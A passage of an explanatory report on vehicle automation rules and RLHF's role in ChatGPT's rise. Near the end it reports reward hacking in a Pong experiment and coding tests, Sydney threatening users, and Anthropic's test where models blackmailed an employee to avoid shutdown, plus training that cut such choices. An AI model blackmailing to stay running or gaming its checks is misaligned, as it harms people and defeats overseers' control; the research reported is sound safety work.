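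Results for individual cities are less consistent. The institute found a 35% reduction in San Francisco and reductions of more than 70% in Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three, at 90%. The two studies counted different crashes, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on either study's figure for a single city.

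### The suspension from freeways

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the state acted because three cars had driven into a closed construction zone south of San Francisco on 5 November and another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo had already suspended freeway rides for more than two months and made corrections after similar incidents in May.

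Waymo again stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars still provided more than half a million rides a week on other streets, and it kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

The ban is consistent with the 82% figure, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. Waymo also says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have affected its crash rate however often they happened. But a car that enters a construction zone at freeway speed could easily kill someone, and the regulator had good reason to act before that happened.

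Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo changes its software so often that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven on older versions. He also objected to calling the service autonomous, because remote staff help when a car has trouble. Those staff make some decisions, but they don't watch every car all the time, so the cars have far more autonomy than a Tesla with a supervising driver.

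### Whether driver assistance was necessary

Waymo was carrying the public in driverless cars about five years before Tesla began its supervised taxi service, and it did so without selling driver assistance, so assistance was not a necessary step. It was not enough either, since many carmakers have sold similar features for years without producing a driverless car. Both companies did benefit from computer-controlled brakes, which earlier safety features had made standard.

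Driver assistance may still have been necessary for Tesla. Google could pay for a decade of research with profits from its other businesses, whereas Tesla needed products to sell. Tesla's customers also bought the sensors and did much of the test driving. Its taxi fleet grew from about a dozen cars to more than 1,300 in 18 months, which suggests this preparation helped. But Tesla also started its taxi service later, after AI had improved and Waymo had shown regulators and passengers that such a service could work.

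Americans would still have had driverless taxis from 2020 if Tesla had never released Autopilot. Autopilot can more reasonably be credited with Tesla's own taxi fleet and much of the driving that private owners now leave to their cars while they are supposed to be watching.

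## Driver-monitoring cameras and the rules for hands-free driving

Google learned from in-car recordings that its employees were napping at the wheel. A driver-monitoring camera can detect this as it happens, and the car can respond within seconds. Carmakers introduced such cameras to protect drowsy and distracted drivers. General Motors then used one to let people take their hands off the wheel, and United Nations vehicle rules later made eye monitoring a condition of hands-free driving.

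### How a camera judges attention

The camera usually sits on the steering column or dashboard, and infrared lamps light the driver's face so that the camera also works at night. Software finds landmarks such as the nose and the corners of the eyes and uses them to estimate where the head is pointing. It uses the pupils to estimate where the eyes are pointing, and it also measures the gap between the eyelids.

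Drivers look away from the road in two main ways. Some turn the whole head, which engineers call an owl movement, and others move only their eyes, like a lizard. A camera that tracks only the head misses the second kind. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2024), a late draft of the tests that the European car-rating body planned for 2026, covers both. The table gives its main thresholds.

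| Driver's state | What the camera has to detect |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
| Repeated short distractions | Looks away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more |
| Unresponsive | Eyes closed for 6 seconds or more, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a warning |

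Drowsiness builds up more gradually. One common measure is

P = (time with the eyelids at least 80% closed) / (total time)

over a minute or more. A rising P suggests that the driver is getting sleepy, even if no single blink is long enough to count as a microsleep.

The car first warns the driver with a light and a sound or vibration. Euro NCAP also gives points to cars that, when the driver is distracted, warn of a collision or brake at least 0.2 seconds earlier than they would for an attentive driver. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 5.6 metres in that time. If the driver is unresponsive, the car should slow to a safe stop.

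Like the detectors proposed for lone airline pilots, these cameras have trouble with dark sunglasses. Euro NCAP accepts that dark sunglasses, a hat or a long fringe may hide the eyes, as long as the car alerts the driver within ten seconds that monitoring has stopped working. Cameras also cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it.

### Warnings for drowsy and distracted drivers

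Volvo's Driver Alert System, the first system in a production car to detect drowsy driving, monitored the car's movement rather than the driver. It used a forward-facing camera to detect when the car was drifting in its lane, according to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*. Many later systems detected steering movements typical of a tired driver, often taking into account the length of the journey and the time of day. The European Union has made drowsiness warnings compulsory.

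Distraction warnings followed, and every new car and van in the EU has had to have one since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023) require the car to warn a driver who looks down, such as at a phone in the lap, for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above, or for more than 6 seconds at 20 km/h or above. In 3.5 seconds, a car travels 49 metres at 50 km/h and 126 metres at 130 km/h.

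The requirement has large gaps. It covers looking down, so it doesn't require a warning when a driver turns round to speak to a child in the back. Drivers can also switch the warnings off, though they come back on when the car is next started. The Commission estimates that its whole package of vehicle safety rules could save more than 25,000 lives by 2038, according to ERTICO's *Safer cars, safer roads*. The camera's share of those lives may be small, because the package also includes emergency braking, for which the evidence is much better.

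A camera that only warns drivers when they look away adds no autonomy, because a person is still driving. But the Commission also hopes that the new requirements will encourage adoption of driver assistance.

### Super Cruise

GM's Super Cruise, launched in 2017 on the 2018 Cadillac CT6, checks the driver's eyes because a hands-free car can't check for a driver through the steering wheel the way Tesla's Autosteer did. Digital Today reports that an infrared camera tracks the driver's gaze and that the system works only on roads GM has mapped in advance, such as highways.

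If a driver using Super Cruise looks away for too long, a light on the steering wheel flashes. If the driver doesn't respond, the light turns red and the car sounds an alert or vibrates the seat, then plays a spoken warning. If these warnings fail, the car slows to a stop and calls for help. Super Cruise is still partial automation (SAE Level 2).

The camera was better in an important respect than the hands-on-wheel check it replaced, since a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. But it also removed a reason to keep a hand there, and a driver whose hands are in their lap has to move them before steering around anything.

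In April 2026 GM announced that customers had driven a billion miles hands-free with Super Cruise. GM (2026) counted nearly 750,000 vehicles with the system, an average of about 1,300 hands-free miles per vehicle since 2017. Motor1's *GM Super Cruise Just Reached A Major Milestone* adds that customers had used it on 28.7 million trips in the past year. These figures measure how much drivers use Super Cruise and don't show whether it is safe.

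GM calls Super Cruise the "cornerstone" of its plan for more autonomy and says it learns from the miles its customers drive. The next step is a Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028 whose driver may look away from the road on suitable highways. InsideEVs (2026) reports that this car will also have lidar, which measures distances with laser light. So GM evidently doesn't think driver monitoring and a billion miles of experience are enough for eyes-off driving.

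Super Cruise is good evidence that a camera made one kind of autonomy possible, because supervised hands-free driving needs some way to check that the driver is paying attention. No American rule forced GM to fit the camera. Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and there was no federal standard for driver monitoring in 2017. The requirement came from GM's own management, which could in principle have decided otherwise.

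### How Tesla relaxed its checks

In 2021 Tesla added a camera inside the car to supplement its steering-wheel check. In 2024 a new version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) stopped regularly requiring drivers to touch the wheel, as long as the camera could see that they were watching the road. Much like GM's change, this replaced one check with another.

Tesla later decided to tolerate more phone use by drivers, although its camera could detect a phone as well as before. In December 2025, a user on X asked Elon Musk whether the latest version let drivers text at the wheel. He replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Tesla's instructions still required drivers to pay attention, and nearly every American state bans texting while driving.

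How this affected safety is unclear, because Tesla's crash figures are disputed and don't isolate the effect of the monitoring. But the episode shows that a camera alone doesn't guarantee strict monitoring, since a software update can change how long a driver may look away.

### Ratings and experiments

In March 2024 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published its first ratings of how well partial automation systems guard against misuse. The criteria included driver monitoring, the warnings and what the car does when the driver ignores them. Of 14 systems, the institute rated one acceptable (Lexus's Teammate), two marginal, including Super Cruise, and 11 poor, including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. It was rating the systems' design, so a poor rating doesn't mean that cars with that system crash more often.

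Euro NCAP's draft for 2026 gives carmakers a stronger incentive to monitor drivers, which is worth 25 of the 30 points for driver engagement. If a model is available with assisted driving, that system must score at least 50% in a separate assessment of how well it monitors and works with the driver. Otherwise the model can't earn any of the 25 points, even if it warns distracted drivers.

In tests that the American Automobile Association published in 2022, cars with cameras warned inattentive drivers sooner and more persistently than cars that relied on steering-wheel monitoring. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety suggests why steering-wheel monitoring is a poor measure of attention. Fourteen people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for 12,161 miles and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. About half came when the driver already had a hand on the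 wheel. The drivers also learned to respond just enough to stop the warnings from escalating.

A camera can make people look at the road, but a 2018 experiment led by Trent Victor of Volvo Cars found that looking may not be enough to prevent a crash. On a test track, 76 people supervised a car that steered and followed traffic very reliably. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. At the end, the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a bag of rubbish, and the test car did not react. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility, but many had come to expect the car to deal with the obstacle.

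The situation was staged, so the 28% figure doesn't estimate how often this happens on public roads. It is still the most troubling result for hands-free driving, because these drivers would have passed both the old check and the new one.

### The United Nations rules before 2024

A UN forum in Geneva, run by the Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), writes vehicle regulations that many countries apply, including EU members. In these countries, a manufacturer needs approval for a model before selling it, so the conditions for more autonomy are written down.

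| UN regulation | Date | What the car may do | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79, as revised | 2017 | Keep to its lane at normal speeds | Hands on the wheel |
| 157 | In force 2021 | Drive in slow motorway traffic while the driver looks away | A driver who is able to take over on request |
| 171 | In force September 2024 | Steer and control its speed on more kinds of road | Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road |
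| 171, first amendments | In force September 2025 | Drive hands-free on motorways | Eyes on the road |
| 171, second amendments | Adopted June 2026 | Start manoeuvres itself, hands-free on motorways and hands-on elsewhere | Stronger monitoring, and reports to authorities |
| 185 | Adopted June 2026 | Drive with no driver | A safety case and reporting in service |

Regulation 79 originally let cars steer themselves continuously only at up to 10 km/h, which is enough for parking. A 2017 revision allowed lane centring at higher speeds as long as the driver held the wheel. If the driver let go, the car had to show a warning after 15 seconds and sound an alarm after 30. The steering assistance then had to switch off within 30 seconds of the alarm.

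Euro NCAP's *2018 Automated Driving Tests* gave a good reason to insist on an active driver. The hardest scenarios were a car cutting in just ahead and a car ahead swerving away to reveal a stopped vehicle. In both, only an alert driver could prevent a collision.

Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, came into force in January 2021. It let the driver stop watching the road, but at first only at up to 60 km/h on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The car still had to check that the driver was available to take over, by detecting at least two signs, such as a blink or a deliberate movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it asked the driver to take over and got no response, it had to stop. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes. A supplement then restricted lane changes to roads where the car can "assess and handle the speed of an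 approaching vehicle", according to *UN R157* (2025), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

The UN rules allowed drivers to look away in a traffic jam more than four years before they allowed hands-free driving with eyes on the road. This order makes sense given who has to notice danger in each case. Under Regulation 157, the car must handle everything until the driver takes over, so its manufacturer has to prove that it can. With hands-free assistance, the driver is still the main protection against whatever the car misses.

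### Driver control assistance and the hands-free amendments

Carmakers asked for hands-free driving well before the rules allowed it. Slides by Bocharov (2021) list the industry's main requests, including "hands-off" systems and cars that could begin manoeuvres by themselves. They also describe driver disengagement as a major contributor to accidents.

Regulation 171 covers partial automation, which it calls driver control assistance. The original text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), granted neither request, but it included empty numbered paragraphs marked "Reserved for hands-off requirements". It required the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, and assistance could switch on only if the monitoring worked.

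The warnings for a driver who looks away follow a fixed sequence, with these latest times:

5 seconds: request to look at the road

5 + 3 = 8 seconds: stronger request, with sound or vibration

8 + 5 = 13 seconds: order to take back control

8 + 10 = 18 seconds: the car begins to bring itself to a safe stop

At 130 km/h a car travels 650 metres in 18 seconds. If the driver ignores the warnings for that long more than once, the car must keep assistance off for the rest of the journey.

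These limits can be looser than those of the EU's distraction warning, which the car may switch off while an assistance system with its own monitoring is active. A driver who looks down at a phone on the motorway must get a warning after 3.5 seconds when driving unaided, but may not get one for 5 seconds when the car is steering. The assistance rules are stricter in other ways, since they also cover looking sideways and require the car to stop if the distraction continues.

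The first amendments filled in the empty paragraphs and allowed cars to operate without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) records. They became binding on 26 September 2025, after no country objected within six months (United Nations, 2025). In a year, the camera's role under the regulation had changed from an additional safeguard to a replacement for hands on the wheel. Some countries had already allowed hands-free driving. Britain, for instance, approved Ford's BlueCruise for motorways in April 2023.

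The second amendments, adopted in June 2026, let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. They also strengthened driver monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reproduces minutes of the January meeting that approved the draft. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked something similar. The chair of the group that wrote the draft replied that each phase was meant to add uses, not to correct safety deficiencies. Norway welcomed the better monitoring but worried that assistance was getting too close to full automation.

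The minutes don't show anyone producing the evidence China had asked for, and the hands-free amendments had been in force for only four months. In May the forum's experts discussed extending hands-free driving to "highway-like" roads, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* shows that Norway again asked what the safety benefit would be.

### Whether watching the driver is enough

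Supporters of monitoring can point out that people get distracted in every kind of car. A camera catches a driver on the phone, which a steering-wheel sensor often can't, and it lets the car brake earlier or stop if the driver passes out. If people are going to use partial automation anyway, a good camera is very likely better than none.

The European Transport Safety Council objects to the hands-free driving that the camera has made possible. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026), it argues that people become less attentive as systems become more capable, and that they are "notoriously ill-suited" to supervising a machine. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, adds that the driver remains legally responsible for everything the car does. On this view, the camera makes hands-free driving look properly supervised, although it can establish only where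 the driver's eyes are pointing.

The introduction to Regulation 171 acknowledges much of this, warning that the better a system is, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it, and that monitoring can't directly detect a wandering mind. Victor's experiment also supports the objection. Two crashes in early 2024 support it as well. In these, Ford cars using BlueCruise, which also monitors drivers by camera, hit stationary vehicles on highways at night, killing three people in total. However, two crashes don't establish a crash rate, and people driving by hand also hit stationary cars.

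The disagreement is largely about what to compare hands-free driving with. Camera monitoring is an improvement over partial automation that checks only for a hand on the wheel. But hands-free driving has no demonstrated safety benefit over ordinary driving with automatic emergency braking and a distraction warning, since IIHS found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The hands-free amendments give people convenience and rely on the camera to keep the added risk small. Regulators could have asked manufacturers to show that it does so before widening the permission a second time.

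### The driverless rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the same forum adopted the first global rules for cars that drive themselves with nobody supervising. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States among the rules' supporters. The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a global technical regulation, which also suits countries like the United States where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The global technical regulation doesn't change American law unless the US government adopts it.

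These rules are based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, the manufacturer must define the roads, weather and traffic the car is designed for, identify the hazards, and support its claims with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads. Auditors examine how the manufacturer manages safety, from development until after the cars are on the road. The manufacturer must also monitor the cars in service and report safety problems to the authorities, and each car must record data that investigators can use.

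The car must drive at least as safely as a competent human driver, but the draft that Sidley describes sets no numerical threshold. This lets regulators judge very different designs, from motorway systems to city taxis. It also makes the assessment depend heavily on their skill, because the manufacturer chooses most of the evidence.

Hands-free assistance required driver monitoring, but a car with no driver has no use for it, so the safeguards are now the manufacturer's records and the regulator's oversight. The two sets of rules share a history. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Canada's representative traces the driverless rules back to talks that began a decade earlier, some of them about automatic steering. This shows that the same institutions moved from one set of rules to the other, but it does not show that cameras led to driverless cars.

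According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the rules should take effect within about a month. That would be unusually quick for a UN vehicle regulation, since new regulations adopted in March 2026 were not due to take effect until 20 October (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, warned that people can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving and said that the true test would come from experience on the road. ETSC points out that the EU has no central agency to collect reports of that experience with assisted and automated driving and act on them, whereas American manufacturers must report crashes to NHTSA, which can order a recall.

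## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the launch of ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model towards answers that people prefer, so unlike a camera that watches a driver, it changes how the machine itself behaves. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern version in 2017, partly because they worried that AI systems would pursue goals their makers had not intended. Five years later, OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which attracted a hundred million users in about two months. Some safety researchers have since argued that a method from their own field helped start a race to build more powerful AI.

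### How a model learns from comparisons

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This makes it good at continuing a document, but not necessarily at doing what someone asks. When researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, what a list in a short program was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and didn't pick one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to give useful answers.

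People first write good answers to a wide range of requests, and the model learns to imitate these answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, the model writes several answers to the same request and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to score answers. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

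The reward model's scores are predictions about people. If two answers to the same request have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

P = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. During training, the reward model's error on each comparison is

loss = −ln P(the answer the person chose)

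Suppose somebody asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. One answer says to blot it with cold water, and the other says to rub it hard with hot water. The reward model gives them scores of 2 and 1, so it predicts that a person will choose the first with probability

e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73

If the person chooses it, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the person chooses the hot water, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a push nearly three times as strong. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores come to reflect the raters' usual preferences, including any common mistakes about carpets.

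In the last step, the language model does not simply chase the highest score. It tries to maximise

score − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

where p_new is the probability that it now gives this answer, p_old is the probability before this step began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.23 points. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because the reward model has seen only a limited range of text and may give high scores to strange answers that no person would like.

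### The 2017 experiments

The method's first big success came with simulated robots and old video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) began *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with the problem of getting a robot to scramble an egg. Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, and nobody knows how to write a formula that measures how well an egg is scrambled. An engineer can write a rough substitute, but the robot may then score well without doing what the engineer wanted. The researchers connected this problem to wider worries about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values.

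The researchers had people watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and choose the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 choices produced nearly the same performance as training on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 choices, the agent improved on most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also used 900 choices, collected in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, although they did not know how to write a reward for a backflip.

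One failure showed why people have to keep giving feedback. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. The agent was exploiting a reward model that had captured only part of the game.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model scored the rest. No person could have watched thousands of hours of play, so this mainly made a new human check affordable rather than replacing an existing one. For a typical Atari game, the researchers estimated the cost at about $36 for human labour at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing.

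RLHF meets the definition of a safety feature reasonably well, since its inventors stated a safety motive in their paper's introduction when the method was new. There they also wrote that overcoming the problem would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". They presented the work as a step towards using reinforcement learning for complicated real-world tasks, so they intended it to advance both safety and capabilities.

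### Language models and OpenAI's safety team

Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, wanted to build more ambitious methods on RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Like RLHF, these methods depend on costly human judgements, and before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought training on such judgements was impractical. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalls trying the idea on a small language model in mid-2017, with unpromising results. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then and built a larger team, which completed its first project with language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready to use in products.

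OpenAI's safety researchers also helped make the models bigger. Anthropic's founders, several of whom had worked at OpenAI, recalled in a filmed conversation in 2024 that early work on scaling (improving models by adding data and computing power) took place within OpenAI's safety team. They said the team did this work because it wanted to forecast AI progress and because the models of the time were not good enough for RLHF to work well.

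The people recalling this now run an AI company and have an interest in presenting scaling as part of safety. Their account is also only part of the history. Language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design these models are based on, and Alec Radford's early work at OpenAI on training transformers to predict text was unrelated to safety. Still, if the founders' account is right, RLHF gave safety researchers a reason to want larger models before it led to any product. Christiano thinks the involvement of safety-minded people in training language models is a better argument against their work than RLHF is.

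### InstructGPT

In 2022 OpenAI's alignment team reported results for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers, mostly to requests from customers. The team trained models of three sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

Raters preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3). Giving GPT-3 some well-chosen examples to imitate reduced this to 71% (±4). The final training of the large InstructGPT used less than 2% as much computing as the original training of GPT-3 (60 petaflop/s-days against 3,640).

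Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. They also had a safety reason to care how alignment affected performance, because developers may avoid a safety method that makes a model worse at other things. Researchers call this loss of performance an alignment tax. The team's first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, but they recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. A low alignment tax makes developers more likely to adopt a safety method, and it also makes the resulting product more attractive.

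The effect on harm was mixed. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. Without that request it did no better, and when asked for toxic language it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The team had told raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, and the model usually followed harmful instructions too. RLHF had made the model easier to direct, which prevents accidents but also helps people who want to do harm.

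### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on a free web page on 30 November 2022. It had used RLHF to train a newer model from its GPT-3.5 series to hold conversations. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application at that time.

ChatGPT had little autonomy at first. It answered one message at a time, and a person read each answer before acting on it. But people's exposure to its answers grew. If RLHF halves the share of answers that contain invented facts, doubling the number of questions brings the total number of such answers back to its old level, and ChatGPT's use far more than doubled. Whether this left people worse informed depends on where they would otherwise have looked, since a wrong answer from a chatbot may have replaced a wrong answer from a website.

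The launch matters to the history of autonomy mainly because it led Google and Microsoft to compete openly over AI products and drew investment into the models from which companies later built agents. If RLHF was responsible for ChatGPT's success, it contributed to autonomy through that investment, even if it had no technical role in the agents.

### Christiano and his critics

Eight weeks after the launch, Christiano defended his work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line" because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought somebody would certainly have developed it by then anyway. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some on training language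 models, had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

He also saw little value in delaying the early, harmless stages, because he expected most useful safety research to happen once researchers had systems close to the dangerous kind. He thought that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and the eventual surprise would have caused a more abrupt rush.

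Critics replied in the comments below his post. One argued that RLHF was almost the only real difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF deserved at least half the credit. He also said that no other lab had set up its own RLHF system between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. (DeepMind had described a chatbot trained with human feedback, Sparrow, in September 2022, but Irving had moved there and helped develop it.) The lack of independent RLHF systems in that period is the critics' best evidence that RLHF wasn't inevitable, at least not so soon.

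Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. In his view, ChatGPT had revealed how good language models already were, and the release of GPT-4 would have done the same a few months later. It then turned out that the two men were using different totals. The critic put all AI investment in 2023, including spending inside large companies, at $200 billion to $500 billion. Against that total, the extra investment comes to

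10 / 500 = 2% to 10 / 200 = 5%

and Christiano said he could probably agree with that. He estimated that the launch had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic thought it was eight to sixteen. These figures are guesses, and they describe the launch as a whole, of which RLHF was one part.

The launch may also have done damage beyond a change in timing of a few weeks. The critic was at least as worried that it had brought more companies into the race, including two giants that he expected to be less careful than the specialised labs and harder to regulate. Neither man tried to estimate this effect, which could easily matter more than the change in timing. However, large companies sometimes favour regulation because they can afford the costs better than small competitors can.

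### Text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the chat page

OpenAI's products allow a partial test of Christiano's claim that other training would have done nearly as well. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, which it offered to developers from early 2022, by supervised fine-tuning on good answers, some written by people and some generated by models and given top marks by raters. It trained text-davinci-003, released in the same week as ChatGPT, with full RLHF. According to Christiano, direct comparisons on similar tasks showed that the newer model was only modestly better.

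That supports him, but both models learned from human ratings. The comparison therefore tests the reward model and reinforcement learning, and can't show how well OpenAI would have done without any human feedback.

The InstructGPT experiment favours the critics more. Raters there preferred the full RLHF model to one that had only imitated good answers 73% of the time. By the formula for preferences, this corresponds to a lead of about 1.0 points, and the 85% preference over GPT-3 to a lead of about 1.7:

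ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.0

ln(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.7

By this rough estimate, reinforcement learning provided more than half of the total improvement, so it is hard to say that the imitating model did "nearly as well". But that model had learned from only about 13,000 requests, and more or better examples might have closed some of the gap.

Average quality may also matter less to a company than the worst answers, which users post online. The critics thought RLHF made the most difference to these worst answers. Their example was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which called itself Sydney and insulted and threatened some users. They believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the simpler method did not produce a product a company could sell. This was an outsider's guess about Microsoft's training, and even if it was right, poor training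 data could explain the behaviour. The chatbot also read web pages, which gave hostile users another way to manipulate it.

The argument that the chat page was the main cause is simpler. Developers had been using text-davinci-002 for months without causing a public sensation, although its answers were apparently not much worse than its successor's. They used it through a paid interface designed for programmers, whereas anyone could open ChatGPT and start typing. The model's quality still mattered somewhat. One person who had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out, and others noticed that it kept track of longer exchanges.

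OpenAI changed the training, the interface and the price at about the same time, so their contributions to ChatGPT's success can't be separated precisely. The free chat page was probably the main reason ChatGPT spread when it did, since a similar model without one had attracted little attention. RLHF made the answers noticeably better and probably made it easier for OpenAI to release the chatbot to the public. Without RLHF, a popular chatbot would very likely still have appeared, perhaps within a year, because the underlying models were improving quickly and several groups were already training theirs to follow instructions.

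### Agents and rewards without human judges

An agent that spends hours writing and testing software needs skills that ChatGPT did not have in 2022. Developers now teach many of these skills through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result. In the simplest version, a model earns 1 point if its code passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. No person has to compare answers, so a company can run as many attempts as its computers allow.

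Reinforcement learning with automatic rewards uses algorithms closely related to those of RLHF, and OpenAI's early RLHF team had to build many of the tools for applying reinforcement learning to language models. This is some evidence of reuse. But reinforcement learning with automatic rewards is older than RLHF, and the 2017 experiments used it as their baseline. AI labs would have had good reason to try it on language models even if no one had trained a chatbot with human feedback.

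OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, also suggests that the skills themselves do not depend on safety training. The researchers trained a small reasoning model on mathematics, coding and similar tasks with no safety training, and it scored about as well on science and programming tests as they expected for its size. RLHF may still have made agents more attractive to customers, who want a program that understands an instruction and doesn't insult them. But it probably contributed much less than automatic rewards did to how long an agent can work alone.

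Automatic rewards bring back the problem that RLHF was supposed to solve. A set of tests, like a formula for scoring scrambled eggs, only approximates what people want. To measure how often models exploit this gap, the OpenAI researchers use coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, such as one that requires a program to run faster than any program could.

### When an agent has learned its manners in chat

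RLHF might still make agents safer if models also apply what they learn in conversation when they use tools, but Anthropic found in 2025 that this could fail badly. In a test with a fictional scenario, a model with access to a company's email discovered that an employee planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed the employee.

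Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether some part of Claude's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that the main problem was a gap in Claude 4's alignment training, nearly all of which had consisted of ordinary RLHF conversations without tools. That had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but not for agents. In situations unlike its safety training, the model apparently fell back on the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about AI systems that turn on people.

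Good behaviour in conversation had therefore been weak evidence of how a model would behave as an agent, just as a safe record with two pilots is weak evidence that flying with one is safe. The researchers then tried different ways to fill the gap, starting with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the share of test runs in which the model took the unethical option, across several fictional dilemmas. A token is a word or part of a word.

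| Additional training | Amount of text | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more explanation of the AI's values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of these explained examples | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

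The last row is the most encouraging. In the advice conversations, a person had the dilemma and the model only discussed it, so the training looked quite different from the test. Yet it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test, and this model also behaved best in a broader set of automated audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

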